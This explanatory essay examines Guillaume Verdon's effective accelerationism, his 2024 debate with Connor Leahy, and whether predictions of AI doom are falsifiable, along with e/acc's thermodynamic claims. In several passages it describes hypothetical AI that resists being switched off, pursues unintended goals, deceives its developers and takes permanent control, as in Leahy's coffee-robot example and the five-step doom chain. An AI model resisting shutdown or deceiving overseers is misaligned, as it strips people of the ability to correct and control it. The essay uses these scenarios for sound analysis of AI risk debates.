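# Guillaume Verdon, effective accelerationism and the charge that AI doom is unfalsifiable

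## Who Verdon and Leahy are, and what "unfalsifiable" means

Guillaume Verdon is a Canadian physicist who founded Extropic, a company that designs computer chips for artificial intelligence. He also co-founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, under the name "Beff Jezos", a play on Jeff Bezos. This online movement began in 2022. It favours faster technological progress, especially in AI, and opposes central control of it. Its main opponents think that advanced AI will probably, or quite possibly, cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. That prediction is usually called "AI doom", and a person's "p(doom)" is how probable they think it is. Verdon and others around e/acc reject the prediction as unscientific, driven by fear and unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. In February 2024 Verdon debated the matter for about three hours with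 Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who takes the danger seriously.

### Verdon's work and Extropic

Verdon started out studying black holes and the early universe. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, he said he had hoped to find a few equations for the whole universe but lost faith in that project. He came to think that people would understand nature better by building machines to help them, so he turned to quantum machine learning, which tries to run learning algorithms on quantum computers. These computers can represent the behaviour of very small things more directly than ordinary ones can. At Google he helped write TensorFlow Quantum, a software library for such programs, and he later worked at X, the laboratory for experimental projects owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

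After about eight years in the field, he decided he had been studying the wrong scales. Quantum mechanics matters most for the very small and gravity for the very large. Proteins, cells and most of daily life lie in between, where heat keeps everything jostling and thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, matters most.

That change of mind led him to co-found Extropic in 2022. Extropic's chips use the random fluctuations in their transistors, which an ordinary chip spends energy overcoming to hold each bit at 0 or 1. Their basic element, a "pbit", flickers between 0 and 1 with odds that a programmer can set, and its links to neighbouring pbits shift those odds. Generative AI models draw samples from probability distributions, so hardware that samples physically might do the same job with much less power.

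Verdon still runs Extropic. On 29 July 2026 the US government signed a letter of intent to give the company up to $75 million in return for a minority stake. The sum is the fourth-largest among the seven companies in NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. The letter is non-binding (Extropic, 2026), and the money depends on a final agreement and on technical milestones. The money would pay for the first clusters of Z1, the company's first production-scale chip, and for a successor, Z1.5, built at an American foundry. In September Extropic introduced *Z1T* (2026), a family of models that resemble the transformers behind today's chatbots but have far fewer connections, to suit the chip's sparse wiring. The design splits the work between Z1 chips and conventional processors, and averages many noisy readings from the pbits to get ordinary numbers. Extropic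 estimates that the design is more than a hundred times as energy-efficient as a graphics processor.

The government stake is a little awkward for Verdon, who had told Fridman that he wanted "separation of AI and state". But he said he feared a cartel between the government and the largest AI firms, and Extropic is a small challenger to the dominant chipmakers.

### How e/acc began, and its aims

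Verdon has told the story of e/acc several times, and the versions agree on the main points. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), he recalled feeling isolated in 2021, when the pandemic was in its second year, the mood was bleak, and his work at Google X was too secret to discuss. He began joining Twitter Spaces, live audio chats on the platform now called X, often at three in the morning. An anonymous account let him try out ideas he would not have put under his own name. Through it he met "bayeslord", who became his co-founder and whose identity was still secret when Verdon spoke to Fridman.

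The two gave more detail in a conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen and others, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Their chats drew between five and twenty people, who bonded by mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. Verdon thought a friend called Zesty had coined the name "effective accelerationism" as a joke on "EA". Bayeslord was specifically worried about *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the possibility that some future invention would be so destructive that only pervasive surveillance and strong global government could prevent ruin. Bayeslord, who admitted to paraphrasing loosely, said the paper recommended a worldwide panopticon and that people with money and influence seemed to be moving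 towards one.

Verdon gave another motive in diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023). He blamed what he called the "doomer mind virus" for depression among people who had absorbed it, and said e/acc was designed to spread optimism in the same viral way. The founders gave these accounts from memory after the movement had taken off. Their recollections are good evidence of what e/acc was meant to do, but only anecdotal evidence of the psychological effects of predicting doom.

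A first newsletter post appeared in May 2022, and a fuller statement followed on 10 July, when Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points they described as quickly put together. They begin with a thermodynamic account of life, in which matter tends towards arrangements that capture and use up more energy, and then treat companies and states as larger organisms competing for resources. Most of their practical argument is against control from above. They argue that a regulator has only partial information about a chaotic system and has to rely on models simple enough for people to understand. If the people at the top are corrupt or mistaken, they say, the damage spreads through the whole hierarchy. They also argue that central control reduces variety among firms, products and ideas. They borrow a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, which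 states that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variance in fitness within it. By analogy, a society that suppresses variety would lose its capacity to adapt.

The movement therefore aims for growth, meaning a larger and more intelligent civilisation that uses more energy and eventually spreads beyond the solar system. Jezos and bayeslord want markets rather than regulators to find the uses of new technology. Verdon has also called for open-source AI and wide access to computing power, so that no company or government gets far ahead. The founders do not insist that the future be human. Verdon calls himself a "post-humanist" and expects intelligence to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars, although he told Fridman that the most likely future is one in which people augment themselves with AI. He also objected to being portrayed as reckless. He argued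 that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and that customers will then pay for reliable products and for outside auditors to certify them. He rejected a proposal that companies and governments spend a fixed third of their AI research budgets on safety.

E/acc has two labels for people who disagree with it. "Doomers" expect AI to end in catastrophe. "Decels", short for decelerationists, are people who in e/acc's view hold progress back, and Fortune (2023) reported that a favourite target was anyone who wanted to slow AI development for safety's sake. Verdon uses "decel" broadly, and in the conversation with Andreessen he treated wanting to slow things down and wanting to control them as the same goal. The labels overlap in practice, but "doomer" refers to a prediction and "decel" to a policy, and the charge of unfalsifiability can apply only to the prediction. A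 person can accept the prediction or the policy without the other. For example, someone might want to slow AI because of unemployment or surveillance and never think about extinction.

Bayeslord said e/acc's founders didn't want to write "50,000 word lesswrong rebuttals" (LessWrong is a forum where much of the argument for AI doom took shape), so they simply published their principles. This unintentionally left critics less to attack, which bayeslord thought had helped the idea survive. Publishing only principles also makes it harder to say what would count as evidence against e/acc's own view of the future.

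By late 2023 the movement's admirers included Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. On 1 December *Forbes* identified Verdon as Beff Jezos, largely by comparing recordings of Jezos's voice with talks Verdon had given under his own name. The magazine said that naming him was in the public interest. Verdon, whose account had just passed 50,000 followers, confirmed that he was Jezos but objected to being named. He told Fridman that he had wanted people to judge his ideas separately from his job and scientific record, and that his opponents now knew where to apply pressure.

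### Connor Leahy and the 2024 debate

Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained large language models and released them for anyone to use. He then became chief executive of Conjecture, a company working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to a programme note on VoiceRank, he expects present-day methods to produce AI that transforms the world within our lifetime.

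Leahy argues that a machine could be dangerous without being malicious. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking raised the common reply that people could simply turn a dangerous system off, Leahy asked listeners to imagine a highly capable robot ordered to fetch coffee as fast as possible. It breaks through the wall and runs over the cats because nobody told it to avoid them. In the usual form of this argument, the robot also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

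The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk hosted the debate and published it on 3 February 2024. It ran for three hours, without set speeches or timed replies. The episode page, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), divides the conversation into chapters. Leahy and Verdon first discussed whether any technology should be banned, then leaded petrol and the difference between what is and what ought to be. They reached the chapter headed "AI discussion" only after an hour. The chapter on existential risks comes near the end and lasts about nine minutes.

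*On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, a long LessWrong commentary by a critic of e/acc, reports that the moderator rarely intervened and that Verdon's views were questioned far more than Leahy's in the first two hours. The critic found Verdon much more reasonable in person than on Twitter, but complained that he kept moving between modest claims and sweeping ones, sometimes within minutes. Anyone testing his position therefore has to specify which version they are testing.

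### Falsifiability and three different complaints

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability in the 1930s as a way to tell scientific theories from other kinds. A single clear failed prediction can refute a general law, but no number of successful ones can prove it, because the next may fail. Popper therefore asked what a theory rules out, since one that rules nothing out has passed no test, however many facts seem to agree with it.

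Suppose a plumber looks at an old boiler and predicts that it will break down before 1 April. If it hasn't broken down by then, the prediction was wrong. But if the plumber predicts only that the boiler will break down someday, no morning can prove the prediction wrong, whether the boiler is working or not.

People who call AI doom unfalsifiable may mean that no observation could refute it, as with this second forecast. The complaint is fair against anyone who predicts that AI will destroy humanity at some point and gives no date, conditions or warning signs. A bare probability has a similar weakness. We can check a weather forecaster's 20% chance of rain over hundreds of days, but humanity can go extinct only once, and a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with either outcome. Forecasters can fix this by naming something short of extinction that would raise or lower their estimate.

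A different complaint is that nothing could refute the claim in time. The boiler's owner has to decide in October whether to replace it, but the forecast about March cannot be tested until March. Such a claim is unfalsifiable in practice, because no observation that could refute it is available before the decision is due. It still meets Popper's standard for a scientific claim, since a later observation could refute it. With AI the problem may go beyond timing, if the only decisive test of a dangerous system is to build it and see what happens.

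The remaining complaint is about how people behave when their predictions fail. When 1 April comes and the boiler is still running, the plumber says he meant next winter, and a year later he says it again. Popper made this complaint about Marxists, who in his view had started with testable predictions and then reinterpreted them when they failed. But revising a theory after a failed prediction can be reasonable, because a prediction nearly always depends on background assumptions as well as on the theory. When Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated, they kept Newton's law of gravity and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They worked out where to look for that planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Popper accepted changes that opened a theory to new tests and objected to those that only protected it from a test it had failed. To support this complaint against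 people who predict AI doom, a critic has to show from the record what they forecast, when, and what they changed afterwards.

Critics also can't consistently say that doom predictions have failed before and that no observation could refute the claim, at least not about the same version of it, because a prediction that has failed was falsifiable.

Even where they succeed, none of the three complaints shows that AI doom will not happen. No surviving evidence could settle whether Julius Caesar sneezed on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. If being untestable made a claim false, the claim that he sneezed and its denial would both be false, but one of them must be true. Popper did not regard untestable ideas as worthless, and pointed out that the idea of atoms had circulated for many centuries before anyone could test it. Plenty of falsifiable claims are also wrong, such as the claim that the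 earth is flat.

An untestable claim can't gain support by surviving a test it might have failed, so its defenders have to rely on other means, such as the strength of their reasoning or the claim's similarity to cases that people have been able to check. The same is true of the forecast that AI will never cause a catastrophe, because although it is falsifiable, only a catastrophe would refute it.

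## The charge that AI doom is unscientific and driven by fear

Verdon thinks that people who predict AI doom use a bad method and that fear leads them to it. He complains that they can't justify their numbers, that they start from science fiction, and that nobody could ever meet their standard of safety. The word "unfalsifiable" comes mainly from other critics. Verdon didn't use it when Lex Fridman asked him about p(doom) in December 2023, or in a long conversation with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold. The Manifold conversation is undated, but they discussed that week's news about Anthropic's AI models Fable and Mythos, which places it in mid-2026.

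### Verdon's argument

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon called p(doom) "a very sloppy calculation" and declined to give one. He argued that a proper estimate would have to cover every possible future and weigh each by its likelihood. There are too many futures for that, so people imagine a few and count how many go badly. In his view, evolution has made us quick to imagine frightening outcomes because that helped our ancestors survive, and neurotic people do it most. They therefore imagine too many disasters, and their estimates are too high. Civilisation is also chaotic, so a small uncertainty about it today grows exponentially and even an unbiased forecaster would fail. Verdon thinks the laws of physics are the only safe starting point, and that they favour growth. On this view, anyone who stops AI out of fear would be giving up enormous benefits because of a baseless estimate.

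He also said doomers should "trace a path through this Markov chain of events" to doom and supply "a good probability for each transition". A Markov chain is a model in which a system moves from state to state, with odds that depend only on its present state. Verdon said the path very often includes a step that is physically impossible or highly unlikely. As an example, he said later in the interview that many doomers expect an AI that reaches human level to work out quickly how to build nanobots, or microscopic robots. Verdon, who had spent nearly a decade applying AI to the engineering of matter, thought this was much harder than they suppose, because the AI would first need many measurements, either from nature or from an accurate and costly simulation.

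In an audio discussion transcribed by AlphaGrowth, held the day after his debate with Leahy came out, Verdon imagined someone who wants to shut a machine down until we know it has no chance at all of doing something terrible. He answered that "you'll never know", because engineers can barely explain why present systems work. He added that nobody can reverse-engineer a human brain either, yet people have found ways to get along with each other and with companies, which are cleverer than any one person.

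Verdon is right that a demand for proof would block AI forever, whatever the evidence. But nobody knows enough to prove a system either safe or dangerous. His comparison with companies depends on a balance of power, since people and companies keep each other in check only while none can overpower the rest. Verdon accepts this, and told Hsu that the greatest danger was a huge gap in AI capabilities between one company or country and another. Doomers fear that an AI system could gain a similar lead over everyone else.

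Verdon's argument from chaos is weaker than he needs, because chaos rules out detailed forecasts but still allows some broad ones. We can predict that July in Montreal will be warmer than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Where chaos does rule out a forecast, we don't know how large the danger is, which is no reason to think it small. Verdon also can't consistently say that nobody can estimate such risks and tell Fridman that tyranny through concentrated AI has "a much higher likelihood" than the takeovers of science fiction.

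### Multiplying the steps

Asking for the steps is still a good idea, because it makes a vague fear specific enough to criticise. Suppose a doomer offers these five steps. Developers build an AI that is more capable than people at nearly everything. It ends up with goals they did not intend. They fail to notice in time. It gains the means to stop anyone from switching it off. It then uses those means in a way that kills everyone or gives it permanent control.

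If each of the five steps has a probability of 0.5 once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole chain is about 3%. If each has a probability of 0.9, it is about 59%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the demand doesn't favour either side until somebody has argued about the individual steps.

The answer also depends on how many steps we divide the story into. A critic could split each of the five steps in two, give all ten a probability of 0.5, and get 0.1% without having learned anything about AI. To keep the original 3%, each of the ten would need a probability of about 0.71. People tend to give middling odds to anything they are unsure of, so a long enough chain makes almost any event look impossible. Even the outbreak of the First World War would look impossible if someone broke it into twenty such steps.

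The steps may also affect each other. If each of the five has a 50% chance on its own, the chance that all five happen is about 3% only if they are independent. If they tend to happen together, perhaps because an AI that is good at deceiving its developers makes every step easier, the chance of the whole chain could be as high as 50%. An early scare, on the other hand, might make developers more careful and the later steps less likely.

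Finally, a chain describes only one route to doom, so its probability is a minimum for the total. If there are three independent routes and each has a 3% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%. Routes that share a cause would add less, and if all three only ever happened together, the total would stay at 3%. Verdon's doubts about nanobots therefore lower the total only to the extent that doom depends on nanobots. He said that an estimate has to cover all possible futures, and in a Markov chain that means adding the probabilities of all the paths that end in doom.

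Doomers often reply with a comparison to chess. An amateur playing a grandmaster can be confident of losing without being able to predict a single move. Any particular sequence of moves is extremely improbable, but there are a great many possible sequences, and the amateur loses in nearly all of them. The comparison explains how someone could reasonably predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Its weakness is that we know grandmasters beat amateurs because they have done it so often, and there is no such record of contests between humanity and a smarter machine.

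Verdon's own worst-case scenario might not pass his test. When Hsu asked what would happen if the doomers won, he described a world government that takes over the leading laboratories, convinces the public that ordinary people can't be trusted with AI, and uses a single powerful system to engineer consent to whatever it wants. He gave no probability for any step, and said he could "pretty much guarantee" that self-interested people would end up in charge of such a concentration of power. History supports his view of what people do with too much power. But nobody has ever formed a world government, and that step needs a probability as much as the nanobots do.

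### Fear and other motives

Biased sampling is a real problem in statistics, and it could greatly distort estimates of p(doom). Suppose that one in ten possible futures is disastrous, and that an anxious person is nine times as likely to think of any given disaster as of any given good outcome. Half the futures that person imagines will be disasters. A cheerful person with the opposite bias will put the chance of disaster at about 1%. Both are badly wrong, and neither can tell by introspection. To show that p(doom) estimates are too high, Verdon would need evidence about which way the people making them are biased. His evolutionary explanation can't provide that evidence, because it applies to him and his followers too.

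By 2026 Verdon was joking about the diagnosis. When an interviewer wanted to know what he says to a worried person at a party, he replied that he first asks "if they have an anxiety disorder", then took it back. He compared doomers to someone who sees a water bottle at the edge of a table and feels compelled to act because they can't bear the uncertainty. The example is odd, since moving the bottle is easy and sensible. Stopping AI would be very expensive, as Verdon insists, but someone could accept that and still think AI was about to cause a disaster.

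Verdon also told Hsu that worrying about doom makes it more likely. He calls this "hyperstition", the idea that a belief can help bring about what it describes. He says doomers' vivid descriptions of human-level AI inspired the heads of the laboratories to build it, and that researchers who study dangerous viruses may let one escape. Warnings can backfire like this, but they can also prevent what they warn about, as when a family hears that its wiring is faulty and calls an electrician. Verdon's argument also implies that AI doom is possible, since worrying about it could not otherwise make it more likely.

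Even if fear does drive people to predict AI doom, that wouldn't refute the prediction. A man who sells flood insurance has a motive for telling you that your house may flood, but the house may still be on a flood plain. Motives matter more when a claim rests only on the speaker's judgement, as a p(doom) given without reasons does. If the speaker gives reasons, other people can check them, whether or not the speaker was afraid.

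Optimists have motives too. Andreessen's investment firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME, and Verdon sells AI hardware. When the documentary-maker John Greer asked about his pseudonym on Manifold, Verdon said he had played Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character", taking the opposite extreme from the prevailing opinion to create a counterweight, whatever his own views on safety. The confidence of the Beff Jezos posts is therefore a poor guide even to what Verdon believed.

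### Who gains from regulation

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain enough influence over a regulator to shape the rules in their own favour. Verdon told Fridman that fear of AI may serve this purpose. In his account, the largest companies help write heavy rules that smaller rivals can't cope with, and a frightened public goes along. He called safety "the perfect cover" for centralising power because nobody can ever have enough of it. Even if a system is 99.99% safe, a regulator can ask for another nine, and for more surveillance to get it. In the AlphaGrowth discussion he went further and likened some AI safety thinkers to think tanks "paid for by the AI incumbents". Funding records could confirm or refute that claim.

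He was gentler with Hsu. He agreed that most doomers mean well and directed his suspicion at "their boss's boss". He called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a good person who might build the world's most powerful tool and then lose it to someone less honest. Verdon's remedy is wide access to computing power, which he compares to the right to bear arms. Reason put the question of whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI" in the headline of *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). Concentrated power was also a main topic of his debate with Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

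Andreessen had made a similar accusation in the June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), which divided the people calling for AI regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase for the odd alliance behind bans on selling alcohol. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers because they profited from selling alcohol illegally.

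Verdon tends to conflate the question of who would gain from regulation with the question of whether AI is dangerous, and the comparison is useful partly because it separates them. Bootleggers profited from the ban on alcohol, but their profits had no bearing on whether drink ruined people's health. Similarly, someone could think both that AI might kill everyone and that a licensing scheme would hand the industry to a few large companies. The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to be careful about how AI is regulated, but it doesn't make AI any less dangerous.

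### What would count as evidence

Andreessen put the scientific complaint more directly than Verdon. He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" and how anyone would recognise that AI was entering a danger zone. He said doomers mostly had no answer except that nobody could prove doom wouldn't happen. He found this so unscientific and extreme that he would also question their motives, which he said he wouldn't normally do.

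Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, objected that Andreessen was psychoanalysing worried people instead of addressing the issue. The reply found that he made only one argument about the danger itself, that AI has no goals and won't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive. Leahy's example of a coffee-fetching robot is meant to answer that argument, since the robot does its damage while carrying out an order. Andreessen's questions still deserve an answer, whether or not he is right about anyone's motives.

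Three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments for training AI models and whose customers include leading laboratories, made a more careful version of the charge in November 2025. They don't speak for e/acc. They were criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people who predict doom. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods produce AIs with strange goals of their own, and that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

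Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, asked for a theory that makes testable predictions about the weaker systems that would come before a hostile superintelligence. They agreed that asking for evidence from the superintelligence itself would be unreasonable, but wrote that without such predictions the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". They also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had foreseen neither today's language models nor how easily developers could make them behave well, and had then declared their theory compatible with both. Yudkowsky and Soares might have reinterpreted their old claims, or the claims might always have been vague. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu thought the result was the same either way, but the claims would be unfalsifiable only if they had always been vague.

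The demand for a testable prediction is the easiest of the critics' demands to meet. A doomer could name a behaviour that they expect to become more common as models improve, and that an optimist expects to become rarer. This would not require listing the steps to the end of the world or proving that anything is safe.

When Barnett and colleagues' essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected to their insistence that only empirical evidence should count. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. responded to the complaint that the book is full of parables by calling Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate quirk that makes the arguments look worse but no less relevant. Both replies have some force, because an argument can be sound before anyone has tested it. But Barnett and colleagues also criticised the reasoning itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare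 AI training to evolution, which shaped our ancestors to survive and reproduce and left us with a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues pointed out that evolution can change only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly, so they expect it to control the result much more closely.

### When both sides expect the same evidence

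Yudkowsky and Soares discount the good behaviour of today's chatbots because developers trained the models until they said friendly things, which they would then say whatever their underlying goals. Barnett and colleagues answered with an analogy. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office could be a poisoner, because poisoners also bring cookies, but nobody thinks so without specific evidence.

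An example with invented numbers shows where they disagree. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and it then behaves well for a year. If a safe model would do that 95% of the time and a dangerous one 90% of the time, your estimate should fall only to 19%. If a dangerous model would do it only 10% of the time, your estimate should fall to about 3%. How much the good year should reassure you therefore depends on how well a dangerous model could pass for a safe one. The cookie story is persuasive because we already know that very few people poison their colleagues, but nobody has comparable knowledge about AI systems more capable than today's.

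Defenders of the doom prediction argue that the charge of unfalsifiability can apply equally to their opponents. If three plumbers look at a boiler, one might predict that it will get noisier and then burst, another that it will get noisier and then run for years, and the third that it will stay quiet. When the noise starts, the third plumber is wrong, but the noise doesn't show which of the other two is right. Similarly, doomers have made predictions that could have failed, and these distinguish their view from that of people who thought AI would never amount to much. But an accelerationist who also expects AI to become extremely powerful may predict the same observations as a doomer until the end. If so, neither theory is more falsifiable than the other, and the charge applies to both or to neither.

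Critics answer that the burden of proof falls on the person who predicts the end of the world, because people have predicted it many times and a society that acted on every such prediction would ruin itself. They also object to the confidence of some doomers. An astronomer who was 99% sure that an asteroid would hit the earth could tell us where to point a telescope tonight. Anyone who understands AI well enough to be 99% sure of doom, they argue, should likewise be able to predict something unusual about AI before the doom happens.

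The usual defence is that the danger comes from how little anyone understands these systems, so it is no surprise that doomers can't predict the details. That is a fair reason to worry but a poor reason to be certain of doom, unless most of the goals an AI might acquire would be deadly and training does little to choose among them, which Barnett and colleagues dispute. Many people who want to slow AI down claim much less, perhaps that the risk is at least 5% or that nobody knows what it is. An opponent who answers them by calling the danger negligible takes on the burden of proof, because that is also a claim to know how an unprecedented technology will turn out. Verdon is in no position to call the danger negligible, since he says that he has no p(doom) and that nobody could calculate one.

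## The thermodynamic argument and what it predicts

Verdon won't put a probability on AI doom, but he is confident about the direction of the future. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said the laws of physics make it "better and grander statistically". That is also a forecast, so it has to meet the standard e/acc's supporters apply to doomers.

The argument uses two ideas from thermodynamics, entropy and free energy. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's visible state, and it tends to rise in an isolated system. A drop of ink spreads through a glass of water because there are far more ways for the ink to be spread out than to stay in a drop. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. Petrol has much more of it than the warm air behind a car. Living things take in free energy as food or sunlight and give off heat, which raises the entropy of their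 surroundings.

### The argument in six steps

Put in order, the physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* leads to the founders' conclusion like this:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside rearranges itself to capture free energy and to preserve and copy itself. Verdon and bayeslord call this "dissipative adaptation" and credit it to the physicist Jeremy England. This is physics, although England's own version is a more cautious hypothesis.
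2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. The founders present this as physics that follows from the Crooks fluctuation theorem, but it doesn't follow.
3. Life, evolution and intelligence are cases of the same process, because living things that multiply use up free energy faster and intelligence helps them find more. This is partly physics and partly speculation.
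4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism is "a form of intelligence" that sends resources where they are useful. This is an analogy.
5. Civilisation will therefore tend to become larger and more intelligent. This is a prediction, and it is only as good as the steps before it.
6. People should help the process along and follow the "will of the universe". This is a value judgment.

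The analogy in step 4 has some basis, since companies take in resources and then grow or die. But England's equations describe particles in contact with a heat bath, meaning surroundings large enough to stay at a constant temperature. Nobody has shown how to apply them to two firms competing for customers. A software company can also beat a rival while using less electricity.

### The Crooks theorem

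The theorem behind step 2 dates from 1999. Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, used the example of a gas in a cylinder with a piston. Heat passes through the walls, so the surroundings act as a heat bath. In the forward process, the piston moves in at a constant speed and compresses the gas. In the reverse process, the gas starts at the smaller volume and the piston moves out at the same speed. The molecules move differently each time, so each run produces a slightly different amount of entropy, ω. The theorem is

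P_F(ω) / P_R(−ω) = e^ω

P_F(ω) is the probability that a forward run produces an amount of entropy ω, and P_R(−ω) is the probability that a reverse run lowers entropy by the same amount. Entropy here is measured in units of Boltzmann's constant, which is tiny by everyday standards.

If ω is 10, the ratio is e^10, so a compression that produces ten units of entropy is about 22,000 times as likely as an expansion that removes ten. At room temperature, ten units correspond to only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique of e/acc's physics on LessWrong, illustrates the theorem with a billiard shot. Friction turns the balls' motion into heat in the cloth, and the cloth would have to return that heat as perfectly timed kicks for the shot to rewind. A shot that dissipates one joule has an ω of about 2.5 × 10²⁰, so nobody will ever see such a shot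 rewind.

The theorem itself has experimental support. In *Verification of the Crooks fluctuation theorem*, researchers used optical tweezers, which hold tiny objects with laser light, to unfold and refold single RNA molecules. The work they measured during unfolding and refolding fitted the theorem.

But the theorem compares a process with its own reversal and doesn't rank different futures. Suppose a system can end up in state A, always producing 10 units of entropy on the way, or in state B, always producing 20. Reaching A is then about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal, and reaching B about 485 million times as likely as its reversal. A could still happen half the time and B only once in a thousand times, if B's reversal had a probability of about two in a trillion.

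B would be exponentially more likely than A only if their reversals were equally likely. B would then be more likely by a factor of e^10, which is again about 22,000. Verdon and bayeslord write "exponentially" without stating this condition.

### What it takes to compare two futures

England's work began with living things that copy themselves. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, derived the minimum heat that a self-replicator must give off, based on its size, growth rate, internal entropy and durability. In *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), the mathematical physicist David Ruelle derived the underlying relation in a different way and judged the physical principles credible. A replicator that gives off more heat therefore has the potential to grow faster, but the extra heat doesn't guarantee faster growth.

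Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, doubts even this limited link. England's minimum depends on how often a new copy turns back into the exact ingredients that made it. Bacteria instead die and break down into other things, a separate process with no fixed relation to growth. England had estimated that one division of the bacterium *E. coli* produces about 3.3 × 10¹¹ units of entropy. When Kolchinsky put the bacterium's real death rate into the formula, the minimum came out at 7.6 units, more than 40 billion times smaller and so low that we can learn almost nothing about bacteria from it.

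England and two colleagues later tackled the question that e/acc needs answered, which is what makes one outcome more likely than another. After some simplifying assumptions, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, arrived at an equation with four terms. In slightly simplified notation, it is

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln P_rev + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ means the value for outcome A minus the value for outcome B. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit the outcome, so disorderly outcomes have an advantage. P_rev is the probability of the reverse transition. An outcome gains from being easy to undo because a low barrier makes the transition easier in both directions, so this term mostly reflects how easy the outcome is to reach. Ψ is the average heat given off on the way to the outcome, in entropy units. Φ corrects for fluctuations in that heat,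 so dissipation that varies more counts for less.

The e/acc argument keeps Ψ and ignores the other terms. Perunov and colleagues were much more careful, and claimed an advantage for dissipation only when those other terms are equal. They also admitted that finding the reversal probabilities would require knowing every transition rate in the system, and then you might as well simulate it.

Their result also differs from the notes because Ψ counts only the heat given off while a structure is forming. A structure could dissipate a great deal as it forms and very little afterwards, but Verdon and bayeslord are talking about civilisations that go on capturing more and more energy.

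### Experiments and simulations

Perunov and colleagues illustrated the equation with a single particle that starts in the middle of three states and can hop left or right. An outside force rhythmically raises and lowers the left-hand state and the barrier in front of it, while keeping the return to the middle equally hard from both sides. The particle then tends to hop left, and those hops reliably give off heat, while hops to the right give off none. In a second model, two routes lead to the same state, and the force drives them out of step. Stronger driving makes the heat vary more without changing its average, and the particle reaches that state less often.

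They also described a simulated chemical mixture that they shook at a chosen frequency. The mixture changed until it resonated at that frequency. In another group's experiment, silver nanorods assembled under coloured light and similarly came to match the light's frequency.

Later work has extended the idea, still on a small scale. *Energetics of self-organization in a dissipative two-site quantum system* (2025) cites experimental confirmation of this kind of relation in self-organising biomolecules. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) applies the idea to a two-state quantum system, and its references include work on "energy-avoiding" as well as "energy-seeking" behaviour. This is decent support for step 1 in small, controlled systems, but those systems are very different from an economy.

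More dissipation doesn't always make the parts of a cell work better. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (Baiesi and Maes, 2017) models kinesin, a protein that carries cargo around cells and uses ATP as fuel. As the ATP concentration rose from 1 to 10 millimolar, dissipation kept rising, but the motor's efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell. A model of a biological clock also kept time most regularly at an intermediate level of dissipation. These results count against the founders' claim that using free energy faster is "more optimal", at least if "optimal" means the organism works better.

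### What would count against the prediction?

The Crooks theorem is falsifiable, since the RNA experiments could have contradicted it. Dissipative adaptation is falsifiable too, in systems small enough for someone to measure or calculate the four terms. The claim about civilisation is much harder to test, because Verdon and bayeslord don't specify a period, a place or a measure of success. The claim looks right if civilisation grows, but if it collapses, they can answer that the trend is only statistical, needs another million years, or is continuing around another star.

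We could make the claim testable by choosing a measure, such as energy use. Britain uses less energy than it did in 1970, although its economy has more than doubled, which looks like evidence against the claim. A defender could reply that Britain now imports goods that other countries use energy to make, and that the world uses far more energy than it did then. That reply is reasonable, but the claim is then about the world total, and its defenders should say how long that total would have to fall before they changed their minds.

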